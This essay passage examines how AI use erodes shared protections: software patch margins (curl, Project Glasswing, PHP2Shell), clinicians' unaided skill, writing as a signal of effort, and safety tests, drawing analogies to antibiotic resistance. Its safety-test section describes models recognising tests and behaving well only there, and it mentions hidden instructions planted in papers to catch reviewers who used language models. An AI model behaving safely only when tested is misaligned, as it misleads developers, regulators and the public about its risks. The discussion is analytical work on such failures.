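Suppose attackers need 120 days to find a flaw and build an exploit, a working method of attack. A report of the flaw waits 10 days before work on a patch begins, the patch takes 14 days and users take 45 to install it, which leaves a margin of 51 days. If AI-written reports lengthen the wait to 90 days and AI tools cut the attackers' time to 60, the margin becomes minus 89 days, and attackers have almost three months to use the flaw against people who have not yet installed the patch.

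Keeping flaws secret also protects software less than it did. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so attackers may not need the details that maintainers keep private. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his argument and the resulting need for projects to patch and release faster. A published patch is also a clue, since anyone can compare the new code with the old.

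### A model of the repair queue

Suppose a project receives eight reports a week and can deal with five. The backlog grows by three a week. If the maintainers take reports in order, one that arrives after *t* weeks has 3*t* ahead of it and waits 3*t*/5 weeks. The wait reaches 90 days (12.9 weeks) when *t* is 21.4. From the 22nd week on, a finder who kept strictly to the 90-day convention would publish a new flaw before the maintainers had looked at it.

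More generally, if a project can handle *m* reports a week and receives *r*, where *r* is larger than *m*, the wait for a new report passes 90 days after 12.9*m*/(*r* − *m*) weeks. The results for a project that can handle five a week are as follows.

| Reports arriving each week | Backlog after a year | Week in which the wait first passes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52 | 65th |
| 8 | 156 | 22nd |
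| 10 | 260 | 13th |
| 20 | 780 | 5th |

Like resistance in the earlier threshold model, the backlog grows only above a certain level of use, here *r* = *m*. But waits can become long even below that level, because reports arrive irregularly and some take much longer to handle than others. If arrivals are random and handling times vary widely, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of (*r*/*m*)/(*m* − *r*) weeks. That is under six days at four reports a week and nearly ten weeks at 4.9.

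Recovery is slow too. After 22 weeks at eight new reports a week, 66 are waiting. If arrivals then fall to four a week, the maintainers reduce the backlog by one report a week, so clearing it takes 66 weeks, three times as long as it took to build up.

Daubois writes that unedited AI output describing a crash nobody can reproduce takes as long to rule out as a real flaw takes to confirm. If half of the eight weekly reports are false, the project gets through only two and a half real flaws a week while four arrive. If the senders checked their work first and sent only the four real ones, the backlog would not grow.

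The model does not account for maintainers prioritising reports instead of handling them in order of arrival. A sensible team reads the most alarming report first, which helps with flaws that look dangerous at a glance. It helps less with other flaws, because much of triage is judging how serious a flaw is.

PHP's own queue fits the model fairly well. Between 1 July and 14 October 2026 the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that did not describe vulnerabilities, repeated earlier reports or described faults that nobody could reproduce. That is about eight a week in total, and the team still had a backlog. Daubois says that AI tools have made reports much easier to write and that PHP now gets far more of them. Congestion also spreads to services that projects share. GitHub, which hosts many projects' code, reviews security advisories and issues CVE numbers for projects that ask it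 to, and some of its reviews now take weeks. PHP avoids that delay by issuing its own numbers, but many smaller projects cannot.

### What happened to curl

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that has many billions of installations. For years the project paid a bounty to people who found security flaws, to reward the slow work of searching. Then language models made reports nearly effortless to produce. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for a talk given in October, Stenberg (2026) examines one of them. The report was polite and confident, but it described a function that did not exist and a crash that did not happen, and the debugging session it included as proof was invented.

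Stenberg describes the strain of telling people many times a day that a problem is not real. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying bounties and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled the reports.

False reports became rare, but the number of reports stayed high, and most were now accurate about the code. Stenberg's slides do not show how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty rather than from better models, which were arriving at the same time. Stenberg finds that AI is good at spotting bugs but still weak at judging whether an attacker could use them, so many reports describe ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Several people also run the same tools and submit the same finding.

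Better reports take longer to assess. Each one takes the curl project between hours and days of work. The fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the flaw, but the reports rarely include one. A project can reduce false reports by removing the reward or asking for proof, as an antibiotic committee can discourage useless prescriptions, but true reports are much harder to turn away. In the queue model, curl removed most of the reports that should never have been in the queue and still had too many left.

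The slides list more than two dozen other projects with the same experience, including the Linux kernel, Python and Firefox. Stenberg sees the surge only in security reports, not in ordinary bug reports or proposed code changes. He expects backlogs to grow because the number of maintainers is not rising as fast as the number of reports.

### The Glasswing figures

Anthropic ran the largest publicly documented search for software flaws. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because of the harm attackers could do with it. Within weeks the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers.

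By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws in those projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. Of those 1,752, they judged 90.6% valid and 62.4% high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers and that they had patched 75 of them. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity.

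Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. Others asked for faster reports, and Anthropic sent them 1,129 findings that no human had vetted.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90-day period. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. Finally, even Anthropic's fairly slow pace of reporting was adding to the load on people who already had too much to do.

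The first reason can be checked against later figures. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard, last updated on 2 November, covers flaws of every severity. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026) gives the same counts for May.

| Flaws in open-source projects, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
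| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%. But there were about 149 new reports a week and only about 23 new patches, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%.

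The reports sent by 22 May were at least 164 days old by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to that early batch, maintainers would have fixed at most 39% of it. That limit is somewhat too low, because Anthropic later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Still, the 90-day period can no longer explain most of the gap.

Some unpatched reports don't describe dangerous flaws. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm's check, and some of those will be false. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers may never fix because attackers cannot normally reach them. The average project received only seven or eight reports from Anthropic, which a team able to handle five a week could manage. If the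 queue is the problem, it must be because Anthropic's reports arrive alongside everyone else's.

Organisations that repair their own code have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, and business customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic thinks this is largely because a company can fix its own code directly, while open-source fixes usually go through volunteers and a private disclosure process.

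In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) distrusted the figures. He called it weird that almost none of the flaws had patches, objected that Anthropic was withholding the details, and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. The security firm VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories, but its public ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws and had not grown nearly three weeks after its launch.

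Part of the mismatch arises because Anthropic's ledger at first shows only a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Anthropic reveals the details when the disclosure period closes, and outsiders can then use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic did not alter the finding. By November the dashboard named flaws in Linux, OpenSSL, LibreOffice and dozens of other projects, which answers the doubt about whether the flaws exist. It does not settle Schneier's other point, because a list of one model's findings cannot show what other models would have found. The security firms that confirm the findings also work for Anthropic. Anthropic itself says the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws.

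### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The two flaws that led governments to take websites offline in October 2026 had been in PHP for decades, according to researchers at the security firm Wiz quoted in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026). Both could let an outsider run code on a server and take control of it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of why nobody had fixed them.

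In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the faults from the audit, a developer noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw. The security team thought an attack might be possible but could not find one. Each possible fix had a drawback. One might break existing websites, another might make it easier to take servers down, and a third needed changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus, and because its members could not agree and feared shipping the wrong fix, the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" caused by both the decision process and a lack of resources.

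In the summer of 2026 PHP joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects security researchers and access to its otherwise restricted models. OpenAI's June announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), acknowledged that maintainers were already sorting more reports with the same time and resources. The security firm Calif began its audit on 30 July. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack that came from the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. Wiz followed on 24 August. Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to *Patch the Planet*.

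PHP's developers had failed to turn the problem into an attack in two years, but an AI-assisted audit did so within 12 days. Wiz thought the chain of steps was at the edge of what human researchers could manage and credited frontier AI models with substantially lowering that barrier. The repair took much longer. The Foundation made it its top priority on 11 August, and several people worked on it full time, eventually at weekends and around the clock. The patches came out 71 days later, on 21 October.

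The flaws stayed secret for most of that time. The Foundation and its partners had planned to publish on 22 October, and distributors of PHP had the patch early so that their users could install it as soon as it was published. On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user had broken the embargo without knowing there was one. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes two further breaches. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. Early on 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard released files containing the fix, so attackers could study it while other users were still waiting. The Foundation brought its release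 forward by a day.

Anyone who learns of a flaw in advance can protect their own users but can also leak it. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI drew from the episode, under which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. Forlini's *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (2026) reports that the security firm Palo Alto Networks counted 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations. Agencies in the Netherlands and Finland took sites offline as a precaution, and the FBI and the US National Security Agency urged operators to update. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to check that the update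 had taken effect.

Some of them could not install a patch, because the PHP project no longer repairs versions older than 8.2. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never get one. Those systems would stay vulnerable even if maintainers cleared their queue.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), which uses researchers' nickname for the pair of flaws, reports that the first known attempt to exploit them came on 17 October. That was four days before the patches and three days before the CVE numbers leaked, so the public leak cannot explain it. Somebody may have found the flaws independently, or information may have leaked earlier from one of the many organisations preparing for the release.

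Mass attack attempts began soon after the release, but the damage was smaller than officials had feared. By 22 October Cloudflare, which shields millions of websites, had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported the view of Germany's cybersecurity agency and noted that Japan's banks had gone offline. Six days later Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in attacks on targets in four countries. Around the same time, SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

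Two days after the October patches, someone publicly disclosed another serious flaw, and PHP did not release a fix until 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Attackers could therefore read about the flaw for 27 days before anyone could patch it. PHP fixed seven critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). A team working under time pressure may have to redo some of its repairs, which leaves it less time to fix other flaws.

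*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that, to its knowledge, frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The attempt on 17 October is consistent with that claim, since it came more than two months after the first AI-assisted report. The case for restraint is therefore weaker here than in medicine. If nobody had used AI on PHP in 2026, the flaw would still have been there, its repair still stalled, for the first attacker who tried the same tools. But the same work produced an attack that spread faster than the patch could, and the attack would probably have done much more harm if the exploit had been easier to use.

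### How much attackers have gained so far

Evidence from before the PHP emergency suggests that AI-found flaws had done little harm. In a study for VulnCheck, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, Garrity (2026) identified 1,061 published flaws that people had discovered with AI tools. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws of all kinds, which it puts at 1.4% of the flaws published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. On these figures, attackers were about as likely to exploit an AI-discovered flaw as any other.

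Those numbers measure only part of what matters for the safety margin. A flaw counts as AI-discovered when its finder credits an AI tool, and the people who give such credit are mostly defenders. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to say so. The 1.3% therefore suggests that reporting flaws found with AI had not given attackers many flaws to use, but it is little help in estimating how many attackers were using AI themselves. The number of published flaws was also growing, so the percentage could have fallen even if the number of attacks held steady or rose.

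Garrity also found a large gap in repair. Of 1,611 AI-discovered findings that VulnCheck tracked against a 90-day deadline, 27 had patches by 21 July. The count of 27 is probably too low. The total of 1,611 is close to the number that Anthropic had reported in May, and Anthropic's public ledger also lists 27 fixed flaws, so VulnCheck may have counted only the patches that Anthropic had made public. Anthropic had already counted 97 patches in May.

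Stenberg worries about backlogs and what malicious actors could do with them, but also makes the best argument for welcoming the surge. Stenberg's slides point out that the hundreds of flaws large software makers fixed in spring 2026 "already existed", and that fixing them is good. New findings tend to be less serious than earlier ones, and Stenberg expects the surge to slow eventually. Anthropic expects the same tools to let developers catch flaws before release.

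If they are right, the loss of margin is temporary, but the queue model shows that it can last long after reports slow down. A project that can handle five reports a week and receives eight a week for a year ends the year with 156 waiting. If arrivals then drop to three a week, the backlog takes another 78 weeks to clear. During the first 46 of those weeks, a new report still waits more than 90 days.

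## Human skill, proof of effort and safety tests: other protections that use can weaken

AI use may be shrinking other shared safety margins besides the time available to repair software. People who know a job well can catch an AI system's mistakes. Employers and editors have long taken careful writing as a sign of its author's effort. Developers and regulators rely on tests to find out whether a model is safe. Each of these protections can weaken as people use AI more, but for different reasons and with different chances of recovery.

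### Human skill

The stock here is the number of people in a profession who can do the work unaided and so notice when AI gets it wrong. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) treats it as a shared resource because most employers rely on experts whom someone else trained. A bank that uses AI to assess risks still needs an analyst who can spot a false assumption behind a correct calculation. The stock can shrink if experienced staff lose skills they no longer practise or if employers stop training beginners.

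The main evidence of lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, they used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

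The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the change.

The trial's randomisation does not help with this comparison, because the earlier patients all came before the trial began. Of the eleven limitations Budzyń and colleagues list, the change in workload may be the most serious. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting each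 bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks this gap could matter a good deal.

The results with AI are also inconclusive. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Perhaps they had lost skill and the software made up only part of the loss, but a busier clinic would produce the same pattern. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, although these were rare.

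In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether any loss of skill lasts. In Norway, 13 doctors performed about 5,000 colonoscopies before using detection software, while using it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in those three periods. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before using the software, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate in the last period was no better or worse than in the first.

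Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian trial is only a partial test of that idea. Its experienced doctors gained nothing from the software and may never have come to rely on it, and three of the less experienced ones performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Skill loss among practising doctors is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it so far is one result that has another good explanation.

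Lovett worries most about the supply of beginners. Junior analysts and programmers learn by doing routine work that AI can now do. Firms used to train them because somebody had to do that work, not out of any sense of duty to the profession. A firm that drops its junior posts keeps all the savings, while the eventual shortage of experts affects every firm that hires them. Lovett expects junior posts lost from 2023 onwards to affect the supply of experienced staff only between 2030 and 2045.

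Lovett relies mostly on American payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms between October 2022 and September 2025, while employment of those aged 35 to 49 grew by more than 8%. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to lower hiring. Between May 2025 and May 2026, entry-level postings on the job site Indeed fell by 7.5% and senior postings rose by 14.7%, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

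These figures count jobs and do not measure expertise. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that its data do not show what training people receive or how their careers turn out. Lovett calls the depletion of a whole profession a prediction, and cites a Danish study that found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in the first two years of generative AI. Employers may also keep the posts that teach most. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the work needed judgement. But beginners usually learn judgement by starting on simpler work.

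A shortage of experts would be hard to notice early. Suppose a profession takes on 1,000 people a year, each stays for 40 years, and each becomes an expert after ten. It then has 30,000 experts. If employers cut recruitment by a fifth, the number of experts does not change for ten years, then falls by 200 a year to 24,000 in year 40.

If employers reverse the cut after five years, the loss is only 1,000 experts, but it lasts until the smaller groups begin to retire in year 40. A short dip in hiring is therefore not very harmful, but a long one is. Employers who wait for a visible shortage before acting will already have cut hiring for ten years.

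### Proof of effort

A tailored job application used to be informative because it took time to write. Economists call this costly signalling. If able workers can write a good proposal more easily than weak workers can, they are the ones who will write one, and employers can infer ability from it. The stock that AI use depletes is the link between the quality of a text and the care or ability behind it. A person who writes with AI gains an advantage, but when many people do so, readers stop trusting good writing as a sign of care or ability, whoever wrote it.

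Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for small coding jobs with a price and a short proposal. Before language models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of winning it as much as cutting the price by $26. Once they were common, most of that advantage disappeared, and good proposals no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job.

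They then estimated a model of the market from the earlier data and removed the written signal from it. In the model, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing because they paid less for weaker workers, so able workers bore most of the loss.

The observed effect on the same site was milder. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that wrote proposals for them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million proposals from that year, 17% of them written with the button after its launch. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the button, although some of those workers may have used ChatGPT. Workers who wrote their own proposals lost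 some of the benefit of tailoring them, much as a patient who has never taken a drug can catch an infection resistant to it.

Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or completed jobs in the five months after the launch. Employers relied more on workers' past records on the site, and the correlation between those records and replies rose by 22%. This favours established workers. Past records may also be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

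Scientific writing has lost some of its value as a signal in a similar way. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before formal review. Researchers who began using AI to write produced 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for AI-assisted papers.

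The study cannot show that AI caused either change, and its detector was run only on abstracts. The old signal was also unfair because it rewarded fluent English, and researchers with Asian names working in Asia had some of the largest gains in output. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) concludes from 69,209 articles in health informatics that AI assistance is not in itself a mark of poor work.

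Peer review depends on careful reading by other researchers, which is in limited supply. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) studied ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that reviewed 4,833 papers for its 2023 meeting and 40,458 for 2027. They estimate that first-round reviews for 2027 had taken 188 working years by early November. In simulations fitted to each year's ratings, the conference rejected 13% of the papers in the top tenth by quality in 2023 and 25% in 2027.

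Arbuzov and colleagues did not test whether AI caused the growth, and much of the damage came from how the conference handled it. In their model, the share of accepted papers that deserved a place fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027, and 4.7 of those points came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. Reviewers are also harder to find when authors cannot review in return. According to ICLR, which organises the conference, about 20% of submissions to the 2026 meeting had no author who was also a reviewer.

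Reviewers use AI as well. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at another large conference, ICML 2026, in which some reviewers were randomly assigned to a complete ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were almost identical. In a later anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway.

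That trial shows that the choice between two rules made little difference to decisions. Because many people broke the ban, it does not show what would happen if nobody used AI. Nor does it show whether a reader can still take a thoughtful review as proof that somebody thought about the work. Some AI reviews are useful. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents at the AAAI-26 conference preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But an author who receives one cannot tell from it whether a colleague found the work worth spending time on. Officials who weigh public comments on a proposed law by the effort people put into them would have the same difficulty.

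Stopping AI use is unlikely to restore the signal, because readers cannot see who has stopped. On Freelancer.com, the decline lasted to the end of the period studied. An employer can ask for other proof of effort, such as a live interview or a paid trial task, but these also take up the employer's time.

### Safety tests

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it gives dangerous help, deceives users or ignores instructions. These tests rely on a stock of questions and simulated situations that the model has not encountered and cannot distinguish from ordinary use. When that stock runs low, the developer, regulators and the public may believe the model is safer than it is.

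The most familiar way to use up a test is to let its questions reach the training data. Language models learn from large amounts of text, so a question posted online with its answer may become part of the next model's training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, but 30% of the questions in a test have leaked and it remembers the answers. It scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72%. The inflated score is a false alarm if the test is meant to reveal a dangerous ability, and false reassurance if it measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests.

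Repeated use can make a safety test less reliable even if no questions leak and nobody cheats. Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 10% of cases and a test has 200 scenarios. Chance alone will typically move the measured rate by about two percentage points in either direction. A developer who tries 20 equally safe versions on the same scenarios and releases the one with the best result will typically see a rate of about 6%, although that version is no safer than the others. The more versions the developer compares, the more misleading the best score becomes.

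Test recognition is harder to deal with. If a model can tell that half of the scenarios are tests, and always behaves well in those, a true misbehaviour rate of 10% appears as 5%. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training that rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests can produce a model that behaves well mainly in those situations.

Evaluators keep some test sets private. They also ration their use, because running a private test on a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers, where they may stay in its records. Evaluators can limit how many versions a developer may submit, report only an overall score, and hold some questions back for the most important decisions. Holding questions back resembles the World Health Organization's practice of reserving certain antibiotics.

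Evaluators can measure leakage by writing new questions to the same specification and comparing scores. A large gap between old and new suggests that leakage has made the old set unreliable. This method works less well for measuring recognition, because a model may recognise the new questions as tests too. For recognition, it is better to compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in real use, which the test was supposed to predict.

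Withdrawing a leaked test question for a while does not make it useful again as long as copies remain in the text that developers train on. The usual remedy is to write new questions, which takes experts' time.

### Adaptation, congestion and lost practice

Drug resistance is a case of adaptation, in which a protection's targets change in ways that weaken it. Congestion occurs when demand for a limited service exceeds its capacity, as with overloaded software maintainers. Lost practice means an ability fades, or never develops, because people do not exercise it. The same rise in AI use can cause all three.

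| Protection | Main cause of loss | What adapts to it | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Adaptation | Bacteria | Less use, if resistance has a fitness cost |
| A doctor's unaided skill | Lost practice | Nothing | Regular work without AI |
| A profession's supply of experts | Lost practice | Nothing | Training more beginners, after a delay of years |
| Reviewers' attention | Congestion | Nothing | Fewer submissions or more reviewers |
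| Tailored applications | Adaptation | Applicants | Other signals that take effort |
| Private safety tests | Leakage and adaptation | Models, through training | New questions |

Safety tests are the closest match to antibiotics. Training keeps whatever passes the test, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria alive, and neither process requires intent. Job applicants adapt on purpose, but most want work and are not trying to defeat the employer. Some peer reviewers are closer to opponents. Kim and colleagues note that ICML hid instructions in papers to detect reviewers who gave the papers to a language model, and identified several hundred reviews this way. The method will probably catch fewer people now that reviewers know about it.

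The right remedy for a loss depends on its cause, which isn't always obvious. If the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas because they had come to depend on the software, they need regular days without it. If they were seeing too many patients, a lighter schedule would help and days without the software would not.

Holding an antibiotic or a test question in reserve preserves its value, but a skill fades without use. If a hospital gave all routine examinations to AI and saved its best doctors for emergencies, as it might save a reserve antibiotic, those doctors would be out of practice when it needed them. By contrast, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* sets requirements for maintaining competence as well as acquiring it.

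## Why individuals overuse a shared protection

People can wear out a shared protection without being greedy, because each user gets the whole benefit of using it while the harm is spread over everyone who relies on it. Economists call the result a tragedy of the commons, a phrase from a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. *Do We Need to Put Society First?*, a 2006 article on antimicrobial resistance, retells Hardin's example of herdsmen who share a pasture. Each keeps the profit from an extra cow but shares the damage to the grass with the others, so each keeps adding cows even though the pasture may collapse.

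### The arithmetic of a shared loss

Let *b* be the value of a use to the user, *d* the total harm it does, and *N* the number of parties who share that harm equally. The user bears a harm of *d/N*, and so gains from going ahead whenever *b* is greater than *d/N*, but society gains only when *b* is greater than *d*. Overuse consists of the uses that benefit the user but not society, where *d* is greater than *b* but less than *N* times *b*.

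Suppose one use gives the user a benefit *b* of 1 and does total harm *d* of 20, shared equally among *N* = 100 parties. The user bears 0.2 of the harm and comes out 0.8 ahead, so they proceed, although society as a whole loses 19. If all 100 parties do the same, each gains 1 and bears 20 in harm, which leaves everyone 19 worse off than if nobody had started. Even then, nobody has a private reason to stop, because stopping alone gives up 1 to avoid 0.2. Anyone who does stop leaves the protection slightly stronger for those who carry on, who then free-ride on that restraint.

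A user does better to hold back once its share of the harm exceeds *b/d*, here 5%. If all parties share the harm equally, that means fewer than 20 parties. A hospital group that treated 6% of a region's patients, and bore 6% of the harm, would lose 1.2 from each such use and gain only 1. A charge of more than 0.8 per use would deter even a user with a 1% share. Liddell, Weldon and Outterson (2025), in *Policy Options for Antimicrobial Resistance*, include taxes of this kind and tradable limits among nine policies they adapt from environmental governance. Concern for others can also deter a user. The other 99 parties lose 19.8 in total, so a user that cares about their losses even a twentieth as much as about its own has reason to stop.

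### When treating more people does harm

The formula assumes that *d* is larger than *b*. This is not obvious for antibiotics, because treatment also protects other people by removing infections they might have caught.

*When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?* (Porco, Gao and colleagues, 2012) presents two models of a population in which each person chooses how readily to seek treatment. In the simpler one, people are uninfected, infected with a susceptible strain or infected with a resistant one, and treatment sometimes turns a susceptible infection into a resistant one. Everyone wants to spend as much time as possible uninfected. Overuse never produces a tragedy in this model, because more treatment prevents enough susceptible infections to make up for the increase in resistant ones.

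The second model adds a mild stage of infection that may become severe. Severe cases always get treatment, so people decide only whether to treat mild ones, with the aim of avoiding severe illness. Now the result depends on how often treatment creates resistance and how well the resistant strain spreads.

| Treatment creates resistance | Resistant strain spreads | Effect on the person treated | Effect on society |
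|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Poorly | Good | Good |
| Often | Poorly | Bad, because a later severe illness is harder to treat | Good |
| Often | Easily | Bad | Bad |
| Rarely | Easily | Good | Can be bad: a tragedy of the commons |
| Either | Almost as well as the susceptible strain, or equally well | None, once the susceptible strain has died out | None, once the susceptible strain has died out |

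In two of the five outcomes, the individual's interest conflicts with society's, but only one of these leads to overuse. In the other, where treatment often creates resistance that spreads poorly, people have reason to treat mild cases less than is best for everyone. Where treating mild cases is bad for both patient and public, a doctor can appeal to the patient's own interest. Where it is good for both, restricting the drug does harm. Porco and colleagues leave out side effects and costs and model a single drug with no immunity, so the table shows which outcomes are possible but not how common each one is.

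Colman, Krockow and colleagues (2019), in *Medical prescribing and antibiotic resistance*, set out to prove that prescribing is a tragedy of the commons, and modelled doctors instead of patients. Let *q* be the share of patients with symptoms who receive an antibiotic. Colman and colleagues assume that the drug's effectiveness falls linearly as *q* rises, from perfect when almost nobody takes it to zero when everybody does. An infected patient's risk of serious illness with the drug is then *q* times the risk without it. Since *q* is below 1, a doctor who cares only about the patient at hand should prescribe, whatever other doctors do.

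Across all infected patients, serious illness is 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) of its untreated level. It is lowest when doctors treat half of the patients, which prevents a quarter of the illness. If doctors treat everyone, the drug prevents nothing. In the model, doctors drift towards treating everyone from any starting level of treatment above zero.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that universal use makes the drug useless. Suppose instead that a treated patient's risk is only *k* times *q*, where *k* is below 1. Illness is then 1 − *q*(1 − *kq*) of its untreated level, and the best level of treatment is 1/(2*k*). If *k* is 0.5 or less, meaning that the drug keeps at least half its power under universal use, the best policy is to treat everyone. Colman and colleagues mention this variation and say it would not drastically affect their main results. Doctors would still have the same incentive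 to prescribe, but with *k* at 0.5 or less it would no longer create a conflict between patient and society.

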